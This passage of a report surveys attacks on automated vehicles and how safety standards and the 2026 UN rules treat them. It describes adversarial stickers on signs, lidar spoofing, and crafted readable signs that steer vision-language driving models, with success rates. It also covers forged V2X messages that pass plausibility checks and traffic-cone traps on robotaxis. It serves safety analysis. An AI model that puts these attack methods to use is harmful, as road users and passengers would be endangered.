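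Another of their scenarios also begins at the roadside but could affect a whole fleet. The attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Vehicles stop for them and report an anomaly, and a human reviewer teaches the software not to stop for such signs. After the next update, the attacker uses a sticker to turn the "T" on a real stop sign into an "H" so that vehicles will not stop for it. The attack exploits the company's process for correcting needless stops, so making vehicles less cautious could create a vulnerability.

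Most of these attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify them. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) credits Eykholt and colleagues, who used printed black-and-white stickers, with the first study of how well traffic-sign classifiers withstand such attacks. Physical attacks generally need larger alterations than digital ones because the pattern has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Attackers can prepare for this by optimising the pattern over many simulated views.

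Researchers have also deceived commercial systems. Dede and colleagues describe how a strip of black tape on the "3" of a 35 mph sign made Teslas read it as 85 mph, and how a projector on a drone made a Mobileye system detect a sign that was not there. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) describes a sticker that made a recognition system classify a stop sign as the end of a speed limit. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would work on other cars.

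### A test on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how often published attacks work on cars on the market. They chose three methods for hiding a sign with stickers and developed each on two publicly available recognition models, which gave six attack designs. They had no access to the cars' software.

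The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. One detected only stop signs, two detected only speed limit signs, and one detected both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of the six designs and five pairs three times each. They drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

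The cars displayed every sign that had no stickers. When stickers were added, 28 of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two, both attacks on stop signs tested with the same car, worked every time. Overall, 6 of 90 runs (6.67%) succeeded, while the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory partly explains the low rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. In simplified form, if each of *n* moments is independent and the attack works with probability *p* at each:

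chance of hiding a sign = *p*ⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a car has ten independent chances to read a sign on each approach, stickers that work 90% of the time hide the sign at all ten on only 35% of approaches. A false sign that works 10% of the time fools the car at least once on 65% of approaches.

This kind of memory is a good reason to expect hidden signs to be a smaller threat than false ones, but it does not explain the pattern of results. The car without it resisted all six attacks, while the car that missed stop signs had it. Differences between the cars' recognition models probably mattered more.

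The experiment has other limits. The cars drove slowly, which gave them more time to detect each sign. The researchers measured what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. They also tested no robotaxis, which could also compare a sign with their maps.

### False lidar returns

An attacker can spoof lidar by firing carefully timed laser pulses at the sensor, which records them as reflections from an object. This can make a false obstacle appear or hide a real one. In real-world tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used such pulses to disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its position. The errors exceeded 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, for all three positioning algorithms tested.

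A wrong measurement does not necessarily cause a wrong manoeuvre. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how each error would have to pass through perception, prediction and planning to affect the vehicle's movement. For example, an attacker might want to make a car brake hard for a fake vehicle. Faking one less than 5 metres ahead is difficult with modern lidar. It is more practical to fake a moving vehicle further away and keep it visible to the sensor for several measurements. The software may then predict that it will cross the car's path, and the planner may brake.

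Comparing sensors makes this harder because the camera would show an empty road, but Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that get around this check. In one, a physical object deceives the camera and lidar together. In another, the attacker changes only the lidar data but places the false points so that they dominate the combined result.

Zhang and colleagues also include a category for physical objects and the behaviour of other road users, which covers hostile trajectories and the needless stops that PlanFuzz found. They describe planning attacks as starting from errors in perception or positioning. This does not fit PlanFuzz, which gave the planner correct information. They include hostile road users in the category, but treat them mainly as a source of error.

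### Text that a vehicle obeys

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which interpret images and text together and can produce driving decisions in words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can influence these decisions with a readable sign. Their attacker cannot touch or hack the vehicle and does not know the model's internal workings, but can test signs on the model beforehand and knows the general instructions its developers gave it.

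A sign's wording alone is not always enough to mislead a vehicle. In one scene, DriveLM, a research driving system, correctly stopped despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours. They therefore developed software that searches for effective wording and adjusts the sign's colour, font, size and position. The resulting signs succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM in simulation and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. These rates are much higher than those for the stickers on commercial cars, but the signs were tested on research systems.

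Patterns without a readable message can also mislead such models. *PhysPatch* (2025) reports attack success rates of 23.3% to 38.5%, depending on the model, on questions about what the vehicle should do next.

Ignoring all text would not protect a vehicle, because some signs warn of real hazards. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited real street images and gave a model a simple driving command. When the command was to drive ahead, a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT" made the model turn right. But when a real hazard required it to stop, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. Waymo faced a similar problem with road closures and hand signals.

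The billboard is also hard to classify as an attack on perception, because the model may read the words correctly and be wrong only about whether they apply to it, as with an impostor's hand signal. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of smart glasses, notes that researchers have mostly tested such attacks on digital images and rarely with text in physical surroundings. Zhang and colleagues' review does not cover driving systems built on these models.

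### A vehicle that lies by radio

Vehicles with V2X can broadcast their position, speed and direction several times a second, so others can react to a car they cannot yet see. An outsider can jam these messages or try to forge them. Dede and colleagues include both attacks in their scenarios. Digital signatures help against forgery because they let a receiver check that a message came from an enrolled sender and that nobody has changed it.

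A valid signature on a vehicle's message does not show that the message is true. For example, a driver who has modified an enrolled car could use its valid credentials to report that it has stopped in a lane that is actually empty. The attack succeeds if nearby vehicles brake or change route in response.

Misbehaviour detection looks for such lies by checking whether messages are plausible. Typical checks include:

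| Check | A lie it could catch |
|---|---|
| Is the sender within radio range? | A car that claims to be several kilometres away |
| Do its successive positions fit its speed? | A car that reports 20 m/s but moves 10 metres in a tenth of a second |
| Could a car accelerate or brake like this? | A car that goes from 20 m/s to a standstill in a tenth of a second |
| Is the reported position free? | A car that claims to occupy the same space as another |
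| Do the receiver's own sensors agree? | A stopped car where radar and cameras detect an empty road |

A receiver can ignore a suspicious message and report the sender, and an authority can then withdraw the sender's credentials. A single odd message may come from a faulty positioning device, so the system usually needs more evidence before it excludes a sender.

A careful attacker can pass most of these checks. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s falsely reports that it is braking at 5 m/s². Its messages show it stopping after 4 seconds and 40 metres, with consistent positions and speeds throughout. Only a comparison with other evidence would reveal that the report is false. The receiver's own sensors cannot check a reported position around a bend, which is where V2X is most useful. Vehicles with different views can compare their observations, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this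 depends on good communication and on assumptions about whom to trust.

The safest approach may be to limit how much a vehicle relies on messages. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK's Department for Transport, recommends that an ADS using wireless data should remain safe even if the data are lost or corrupted, accidentally or maliciously. It also urges caution about letting remote inputs directly control a vehicle's motion. For instance, a vehicle could slow slightly for an unconfirmed warning and brake hard only when its own sensors detect an obstacle.

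In this threat model, the opponent is another road user, but the defence checks only the message. If the driver actually cuts in and brakes at 5 m/s², the car's messages accurately describe the hostile manoeuvre and pass every check. The system could in principle look for a car that does this repeatedly, but V2X systems commonly change a vehicle's identifiers to protect its owner's privacy, which makes it harder for other vehicles to recognise a repeat offender.

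### How realistic are the attackers?

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, argue that the most common attacks on machine learning rely on unrealistic assumptions. They examined 14 published attacks relevant to automated driving and identified four things that an attacker might need:

- the model's internal parameters
- the model's outputs, to test attacks on it
- direct control of the data that enter the model
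- a way to place the attack in the physical world, on a road that the target will use

Companies guard their models, and an attacker must already have broken into a vehicle to alter its camera images from inside. An attacker could develop an attack on a different model and hope it also works on the vehicle's model, but Marchiori and colleagues doubt that this works well. They consider physical patches more realistic, though weather and light can make them fail.

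The tests on commercial cars support much of this criticism. Attacks that had worked about half the time on unfamiliar academic models mostly failed on these cars. A success rate reported in a paper is therefore not a reliable estimate of the danger on the road.

In the same tests, however, the two attacks that worked on a commercial car needed no access to its software, and they worked more reliably than their inventors had reported on unfamiliar models. An attacker can try many combinations and needs only one to work. An attacker can also test a car by buying or renting one, so access to the system's outputs is not an unrealistic assumption for cars on general sale. It is less realistic for robotaxis, since a passenger cannot easily run repeated experiments on one.

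Marchiori and colleagues also expect vehicles to become easier to disrupt as more of the driving is automated, even if making a vehicle misclassify something in a particular way remains hard. This fits the street incidents, in which people have stopped robotaxis far more often than they have made them crash.

The critique hardly applies to blocking attacks, because they require no access to the model or its data. The attacker needs to know which road the target will use, but can determine this by booking a ride.

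## Safety cases: UL 4600 and the 2026 UN rules

Hazard analyses and threat models list things that could go wrong. A company still has to show that it has dealt with them well enough to put its vehicles on the road, and companies increasingly do this with a safety case. Safety cases handle the risk from hostile road users fairly well, because a company that leaves it out may have to explain why.

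### Claim, argument and evidence

A prescribed analysis gives engineers steps to follow. ISO 26262, for example, specifies how to rate a hazardous event and combine the ratings, but a team can follow every step and still not think of a particular danger. In a safety case, the company starts with its conclusion, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe on these streets", divides it into smaller claims, supports each with evidence such as test results or incident records, and argues why the evidence supports the claims. Under UL 4600's definition, which Koopman and Widen quote, the result must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". ISO 26262 also calls for a safety case, but only for functional safety, so it would not cover hostile pedestrians.

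*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the method, in which developers also record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. The table shows part of an invented case for a robotaxi. Its main claim is that people who deliberately block the vehicle on foot do not create an unacceptable risk to its passengers.

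| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle does not hit anyone while trying to leave | Simulation; track tests with dummies | No dummy moved behind the vehicle as it reversed |
| A support worker notices the attack within 30 seconds | Staged attacks; records of past calls | Several attacks at once could overload the support centre |
| The vehicle leaves if it has a clear way out | Staged attacks with one or two people | Support staff may have instructions not to move a vehicle near people |
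| If there is no way out, the doors and windows keep attackers out until the police arrive | Tests of the glass; police response times | Attackers have already broken a robotaxi's windscreen with a rider inside |

The argument is that the vehicle either gets away without hurting anyone or protects its passengers until help comes. The windscreen broken in the Marina attack in San Francisco would be the hardest defeater to answer. The company would need stronger glass, faster help, or evidence that such attacks are very rare.

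Suppose the company tries to show that they are rare. If it accepts one serious injury from such attacks per 10 million rides, and attackers trap one ride in 100,000, then at most one trapped ride in 100 may end in a serious injury. To support that limit with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300 trapped rides without a serious injury (−ln 0.05 / 0.01). Even if every one of the roughly 30 Denver incidents had involved a passenger, they would support a limit of only about one in 10, and egg-throwing is poor evidence of what robbers would do. If the trick spread and attackers trapped ten times as many rides, the permitted share would fall to one in 1,000, although the vehicle had not changed.

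The example leaves out both attackers who use cars and the risk to people outside the vehicle. A reviewer could reject the safety case unless the company covered these elsewhere or gave a good reason for omitting them.

### What UL 4600 covers

The current edition of UL 4600 (UL, 2023) applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It covers risks that passengers, pedestrians and other road users create through "accidental and malicious physical acts". It also covers physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, and reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse.

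Someone who parks across a robotaxi's path is therefore within the scope, whether as an attack, as a prank or through poor parking. This avoids the dispute over feature abuse in ISO 21448. A company can use its compliance with ISO 21448 as part of a UL 4600 safety case, but it still needs a separate argument about hostile drivers if it has read that standard as excluding them.

UL 4600 requires a security plan and raises some security topics that may be unique to autonomous vehicles, but it leaves out the details of information security. A forged stop command would mostly come under the security plan because it is a digital attack. Physical interference, such as a cone placed in the road, would come under the main safety argument even when it is deliberate.

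Much of UL 4600 consists of "prompt elements", topics that developers must consider. They must argue that the risk is acceptable despite each one. The lists are not exhaustive, and UL expects teams to add whatever matters for their own vehicle and ODD. For example, a team working on a robotaxi for Denver could hardly justify leaving out traffic-cone traps now.

The standard does not require a vehicle to provide full service in every situation. One of its examples is a crowd in the street at a fire, among hoses and burning debris, while injured people summon automated vehicles to take them to hospital. A vehicle that cannot drive through the crowd could still have a conforming safety case if its developers showed that stopping or staying away did not create an unacceptable risk. They would need the same kind of argument for a crowd that surrounds a vehicle on purpose.

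### Snow, protests and the duty to justify exclusions

Developers can also exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but they must then argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. In an example from UL, a company excludes snow. Snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the safety case must show that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane, and give evidence that such stops will be rare enough for the added risk to be acceptable.

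A company could treat protests the same way as snow, and Waymo did something similar when it withdrew from downtown Los Angeles in June 2025, but the argument is harder to make. A vehicle may already be in the area when a protest starts, and stopping in its lane may be what the protesters want. Attacks, unlike snow, may also become more frequent because vehicles stop for them. And a company can't avoid someone like the man in Denver by excluding an area, because he can follow the robotaxis around.

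Under UL 4600, a safety case should keep up with such changes. The standard covers the vehicle's whole life, including changes in the behaviour the vehicle encounters. According to Koopman and Widen, it also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements of whether the safety case's claims still hold in service. In the robotaxi example, one indicator could be the number of trapped rides per 100,000, and the company would have to revise its argument if that number exceeded a set limit.

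The standard gives less guidance on support staff. It covers remote functions that help control the vehicle and whether the vehicle responds properly to remote commands, but not whether a remote driver can drive it safely. For other human roles, it requires developers to identify what the safety case relies on people to do, but does not explain how to make sure they do it well. This gap is significant for blocking attacks, where the passenger's safety may depend on what the support worker is able and allowed to do.

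### No pass mark

UL 4600 does not specify how much risk society should accept or how to compare the severity of different losses. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk, as determined in the safety case, which gives the people writing the case considerable freedom.

Two companies with identical vehicles and incident records could therefore set different limits and both conform. They could also count different events as losses, because the standard's definition of a loss does not mention fear or confinement. One company might count six minutes surrounded by attackers, while another might count only injuries and broken glass.

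A conforming safety case is good evidence that a company has considered malicious acts and explained why it accepts the remaining risk. It is weaker evidence that the vehicle handles such acts well, because that depends on the limits the company chose and how closely someone else checked its reasoning.

### When a careful stop harms someone else

Koopman and Widen argue that the usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, is too narrow for vehicles without drivers. They write that in practice, car makers identify hazards one at a time and reduce each until it is no longer unreasonable. The analysis concentrates on crashes. A robotaxi that stops because it is unsure what to do reduces its own risk of crashing, but if it stops in front of an ambulance, it transfers risk to the patient.

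Looking only at the total risk can also hide who bears it. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, which many people would reject. In their real example of an uneven burden, the San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases of interference, 11 of them near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with many emergency calls.

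They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is sufficiently low risk. A constraint might require a vehicle to leave the travel lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if the software detects no collision risk. Another might keep robotaxis off a street where one is already stuck. This second rule would also limit the damage from a blocking attack by preventing other robotaxis from queuing behind the trapped one.

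Koopman and Widen's other definitions also suit hostile behaviour. They count a loss regardless of who is to blame, unlike Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They also extend risk to patterns of losses, including a company's failure to respond to a growing trend. Under that definition, the Denver incidents would count as a campaign, not just as 30 inexpensive cleaning jobs.

Koopman and Widen argue that a standard should state directly what it covers, because a company trying to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest reading. They anticipate the objection that the existing definitions are flexible enough, since ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", and society plainly objects to blocked ambulances. Their argument is a good answer to this objection, especially as ISO 26262's narrow definitions of harm and hazard leave little room for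 a broader reading.

However, constraints can conflict. If a man keeps a robotaxi in the path of an ambulance, the vehicle should clear the lane and should not drive at him, but it may be unable to do both. An attacker can create such conflicts on purpose. Developers would need to rank the constraints, which would probably require comparing risks again.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. One is UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is Global Technical Regulation 26, under a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

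Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News suggested in June, when it reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. For the global technical regulation, each member decides how much to put into national law. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text, though it may influence American regulators. The rules will therefore probably not bind the robotaxis in Denver or San Francisco.

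Both sets of rules have four main parts:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, which covers development, production and use, and undergoes regular audits.
- It tests the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that its simulations are credible.
- It submits a safety case, which has to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk.
- It monitors its vehicles in service and reports safety-related events to the authorities.

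According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The driving requirements are correspondingly general. The draft that Sidley quotes requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and says that the ADS should try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. It sets no numerical limits on performance.

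Such requirements are hard to test directly. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) suggests that manufacturers describe how the system responds in relevant scenarios and support their argument with quantified evidence. For a hostile cut-in, a manufacturer could run the same manoeuvre at many distances and speeds and explain each crash.

The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers choose how to apply this benchmark and does not presume that any method is better. For example, they could compare the ADS with a model of a human driver or with a description of good driving behaviour. Records of ordinary driving would show little about how a careful driver escapes robbers, because they contain few such attacks. Describing what the vehicle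 should do in an attack would probably work better, but the manufacturer would have to decide whether a careful driver edges forward, reverses or waits for the police.

The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). One of its recitals calls for documents showing that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users "in the relevant scenarios". That wording could protect a passenger from the consequences of a blocking attack, but only if the manufacturer or the authority considers the attack a relevant scenario.

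### How the guidance treats other road users

The UN forum is also preparing a guidance document, which explains the rules without adding obligations. The latest version dates from 13 November 2026, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Several spring 2026 proposals for the document are relevant to hostile road users, though later drafts may have changed them. The descriptions below are based on the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which don't mention deliberate attacks.

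Under a European Commission proposal, the other road users in a manufacturer's tests should show a sufficiently broad range of real-world behaviour relevant to the ODD. In San Francisco or Denver, that behaviour includes stepping in front of robotaxis to stop them, so an authority applying a similar rule there could reasonably ask for tests of it. But a manufacturer could reply that such behaviour is too rare to be necessary for a "sufficiently broad" range. The authority can also run its own tests within, at the edge of or outside the ODD, but these depend partly on the scenarios in the safety case, so it may be less likely to test for hostile pedestrians if the manufacturer has left them out.

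Under a proposal from SAE, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of a collision during testing. If the ADS played a role, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the problem. This is stricter than asking who was to blame. In one simulated ACERO attack, for instance, a hostile car's feint made Autoware wrongly predict that a parked police car would move. The attacker would bear much of the blame, but the prediction error would still have played a role.

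The United Kingdom proposed guidance on instructions from "road-safety agents", such as orders to pull over, give way or avoid a road. The agent might use lights, sirens, a loudspeaker or a written sign. The ADS must have a way to detect and respond to these instructions, but the manufacturer can involve a remote worker or let the agent drive the vehicle. A remote worker could help spot an impostor, for example by calling the police to check. Letting the agent drive would be riskier without such a check, since an impostor could take the vehicle.

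The drafters have also debated what counts as an "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an organisation called Sentient Futures asked them to include animals, and some experts wondered whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. An annex to the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. The recorded debate did not cover road users' motives.

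A separate Japanese proposal to require marker lamps at the front and rear of automated vehicles could make some attacks easier. GlobalAutoRegs says the lamps are meant to improve public acceptance and help with traffic management and enforcement. About 70% of people surveyed in four countries supported making automated driving visible from outside. But in the crossing game, pedestrians can exploit a vehicle's caution only if they know it is automated. Robotaxis are already easy to recognise by their sensors, so the lamps would matter more for private cars that otherwise look ordinary.

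### "Unreasonable disruption" of traffic

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft UN Regulation concerned unreasonable disruption to traffic. Like one of Koopman and Widen's constraints, it addressed a harm to other people that can occur without a crash.

According to a British proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the requirement allows normal interactions such as joining a motorway, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn across traffic. Other drivers may have to adjust their speed in these cases, but the disruption is not unreasonable.

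This helps with some of the attacks. Yielding to a pedestrian who steps out is a normal interaction, even if the pedestrian is exploiting the vehicle. Stopping permanently for a bicycle parked off the road, as Apollo did in the PlanFuzz tests, would be much harder to defend, even if an attacker had put the bicycle there, because the vehicle could safely have continued.

A robotaxi that waits ten minutes for a man at its bumper falls between these two cases. The man causes the disruption, but the company's choices affect how long it lasts, such as whether the vehicle backs away and how soon it asks for help. An authority could reasonably accept the stop and still object if the company had no plan for ending it. The safety case would be a good place for such a plan, including what happens if the vehicle is blocking an ambulance.

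It is unclear how an authority would check this. According to a British paper from September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements. If the disruption requirement is one of them, much will depend on the manufacturer's argument and the authority's willingness to challenge it.

### Monitoring attacks after approval

In-service monitoring may be the part of the UN rules that helps most against hostile road users, because it does not rely on anyone predicting the attack. According to Sidley, manufacturers must investigate safety-related events and use the findings to refine their list of hazards. The vehicle must also store data about its driving in a format that others can retrieve and interpret. After the Marina attack, Waymo refused to release the video to a journalist. If such a rule had applied then, the authorities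 might have had another source of evidence, though the stored data would not necessarily have included video.

However, the monitoring has to include blocking attacks among the events it reports. In the guidance proposals, SAE suggested treating a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports this. Thirty incidents without injury might not qualify, even if they revealed a method that a more dangerous attacker could use.

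Indicators designed to predict crashes could miss these attacks too. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research to the UN group on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers tested how well different measurements distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. These measurements are useful when a vehicle is moving, but when a robotaxi and the car blocking it are both stationary, the gap is not closing, so time to collision gives no warning. A company would need to count something else, such as the minutes a vehicle spends stationary with the same person or car in front of it.

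Another British paper considers what vehicles should report after reaching a minimal risk condition, which the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition. In GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the causes of this condition are collisions, faults, remote shutdowns, leaving the ODD and failed handovers to a person. A robotaxi that is only yielding to an attacker may fit none of these, so the incident could go unreported if vehicles report only after reaching this condition.

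The UN group is also considering rules on remote support. A British analysis from October 2026 distinguishes between remotely shutting down an ADS, monitoring a fleet, giving a vehicle information, and driving it remotely. It raises the possibility of new requirements for what an ADS should do when expected remote support does not arrive. Such a rule would matter to a trapped passenger whose calls bring no help. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with safety cases and interactions with other road users on the agenda.

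## Which framework covers which attack

Trapping a robotaxi with traffic cones is clearly within the scope of one major standard, clearly outside the scope of another, and open to argument under the rest. The table compares seven attacks under five sets of documents. "Covered" means the text brings the attack into the analysis, though the vehicle may still handle it badly. "Excluded" means the scope rules it out. "Arguable" means a reasonable engineer could read the text either way, and "silent" means no provision deals with it.

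In the overtaking trap, a driver stays alongside an automated vehicle so that it cannot return to its lane. The lawful-looking manoeuvre breaks no traffic rule but causes the automated vehicle to hit something else. The false V2X message comes from a car with valid credentials.

| Attack | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | UL 4600 | 2026 UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
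| Cone trap | Excluded: nothing malfunctions | Arguable: may be feature abuse | Arguable: no obvious asset | Covered: malicious physical act | Arguable: may be unreasonable disruption |
| Assertive pedestrian | Excluded: braking is correct | Covered: foreseeable, with no intent to harm | Silent: no malice and no compromised electronics | Covered: risk created by a pedestrian | Covered: normal interaction |
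| Overtaking trap | Excluded: victim works as designed | Arguable: driver intends harm | Arguable: driving function may be an asset | Covered: malicious act by a road user | Arguable: may be too rare to test |
| Lawful-looking manoeuvre | Arguable: only if a fault contributes | Covered: an innocent driver could do the same | Arguable: prediction may be an asset | Covered: malicious act by a road user | Covered: crash counts if the ADS helped cause it |
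| Impostor directing traffic | Excluded: nothing malfunctions | Arguable: may be feature abuse | Arguable: closest threats concern messages | Covered: malicious physical act | Silent: guidance concerns real officers |
| Altered sign | Excluded: a limitation, not a fault | Arguable: dirt is in scope, sabotage may not be | Arguable: unlisted, but sensor data may be an asset | Covered: misleading sensor data | Silent: no specific provision |
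| False V2X message | Excluded: receiver works as designed | Excluded: cybersecurity threat | Covered: listed threat | Arguable: security plan required, details out of scope | Silent: connectivity left for later |

"Arguable" is the most common mark, given to 13 of the 35 cells. Eleven cells are marked "covered", six of them in the UL 4600 column. UL 4600 is the only standard that clearly covers the cone trap, the overtaking trap, the impostor and the altered sign. It is voluntary, so a company could leave all four attacks out of its analysis and still defend its reading of the other documents. The UN column is the least certain because it depends partly on guidance that the UN forum has not yet adopted.

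ISO 26262 might apply to the lawful-looking manoeuvre because the crash can expose a fault. For example, one ACERO attack revealed an incorrect setting in Autoware that kept the software from doing what its design required. Functional safety is meant to catch this kind of error.

Engineers applying ISO 21448 can ask whether an innocent person could create the same situation as an attacker. A careless driver could follow the same path as an attacker, so engineers have to consider that path even if the standard excludes deliberate abuse. An innocent driver is much less likely to match an overtaking car's speed for 20 seconds while that car repeatedly accelerates and brakes. The question is less useful for someone posing as an officer, because a vehicle that reliably obeys real officers is also easier for an impostor to control.

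Signs and messages can also mislead a vehicle without an attacker, as when a sign is dirty or a car reports the wrong position because of a poor satellite signal. UL includes "misleading data provided by sensors" in the scope of UL 4600, which is broad enough to cover a sign altered by either dirt or an attacker. Regulation 155 covers false V2X messages, but the countermeasure it lists, checking a message's authenticity and integrity, would not detect a false message with a valid signature. The UN rules on automated driving do not yet cover the subject. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group listed "connectivity considerations" among the topics that the original versions did not address.

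### The cone trap as a threat analysis

Suppose a robotaxi company's security team carries out a TARA on the Denver attacks. A man parks in front of a vehicle, puts cones around it and leaves it stuck. On ISO/SAE 21434's points system, where fewer points mean an easier attack, this is about as easy as an attack can be:

| Factor | Cone trap | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than a day | 0 |
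| Expertise | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, since robotaxis use public streets | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: a car and some cones | 0 |

Any total up to 13 means high feasibility. If the trapped vehicle blocks a lane, the operational impact might be major, as it was for the forged stop command, but the operational risk would then be 4 out of 5 instead of 3. If robbers used the same trap on a vehicle with a passenger, the safety impact could be severe and the risk would be 5.

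The standard's simplest rating method, which considers only how close the attacker has to get, gives a very different result. The man does not need access to the vehicle's electronics, but he has to be there in person, so the closest category is probably physical access. That would make the feasibility very low and the operational risk only 1, even though he has apparently carried out the attack about 30 times.

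Before rating the risk, however, the team has to describe a threat scenario, and for that it needs an asset with a property that the attacker compromises. There are several candidates:

| Possible asset | Property | Has the attacker compromised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar data | Integrity | No: the car and cones are really there |
| The command to stop | Integrity | No: it came from the planner |
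| The planner's record that the lane is closed | Integrity | Perhaps: nobody with authority closed it |
| The journey | Availability | Perhaps: the vehicle cannot continue, but it is right to stop |

Choosing the record of a closed lane would make the cones a kind of forged message. This would cover only the cones, because the parked car blocks the road without conveying anything false.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner have already brought ordinary objects into a TARA in another way. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* combines a TARA with the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and applies both to the neural networks that interpret camera images. It treats the network's behaviour as an asset. In one of its threat scenarios, an attacker causes a crash by putting an object that the network has never seen in front of a vehicle. The paper rates the impact and risk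 as high and the feasibility as medium. This attack depends on the network failing to deal with an unfamiliar object, so it differs from the cone trap, which requires the robotaxi to recognise the cone.

The journey is probably the best choice of asset, because losing it harms the passenger and the company. The team could also identify weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The standard's examples include a "missing requirement or specification" and a flaw in an operational procedure, so the team could record that the planner has no rule for getting out of a ring of cones, or that support staff have instructions not to move a vehicle when someone is nearby.

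The cone trap could get one of the highest ratings in the company's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) or never appear in it, depending on how the team defines an asset. ISO/SAE describes the analysis as exploring what people with malicious intent might do and the damage that could follow from "the compromise of cybersecurity of the vehicle E/E systems" (electrical and electronic). The man in Denver may have malicious intent, but on an ordinary reading he has not compromised those systems.

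### The lawful-looking manoeuvre as a SOTIF analysis

ISO 21448 accommodates the lawful-looking manoeuvre much more easily. The table puts the ACERO attack with the stationary police car, in which a hostile car's feint misled Autoware's prediction software, into the standard's terms:

| Term | In this attack |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The prediction software can assign one vehicle's expected movement to another |
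| Triggering condition | A car starts to change lanes close to a stationary vehicle |
| Hazardous behaviour | The automated vehicle keeps driving towards the stationary vehicle |
| Hazardous event | It does so at a speed that could injure someone |
| Harm | Injuries to its passengers or to the police officers |

People could be hurt, and a robotaxi has no driver to brake, so neither severity nor controllability is zero. Engineers therefore have to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk.

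None of these steps depends on why the other car moved. ISO (2022) defines an action as an act or behaviour by any actor in a scene. Its definition of a scenario mentions "goals and values", but according to a note these belong to the function under analysis, rather than to an attacker. One such goal is staying between the lane markings.

The exclusion of feature abuse probably does not prevent this analysis either. A draft of the standard in GlobalSpec's catalogue gave the example of a vehicle's own user fooling a safety feature, with a substitute hand that defeats the check on whether the driver is holding the wheel. The published scope keeps the exclusion but drops the example, so the draft is evidence of what its writers meant but does not settle the question.

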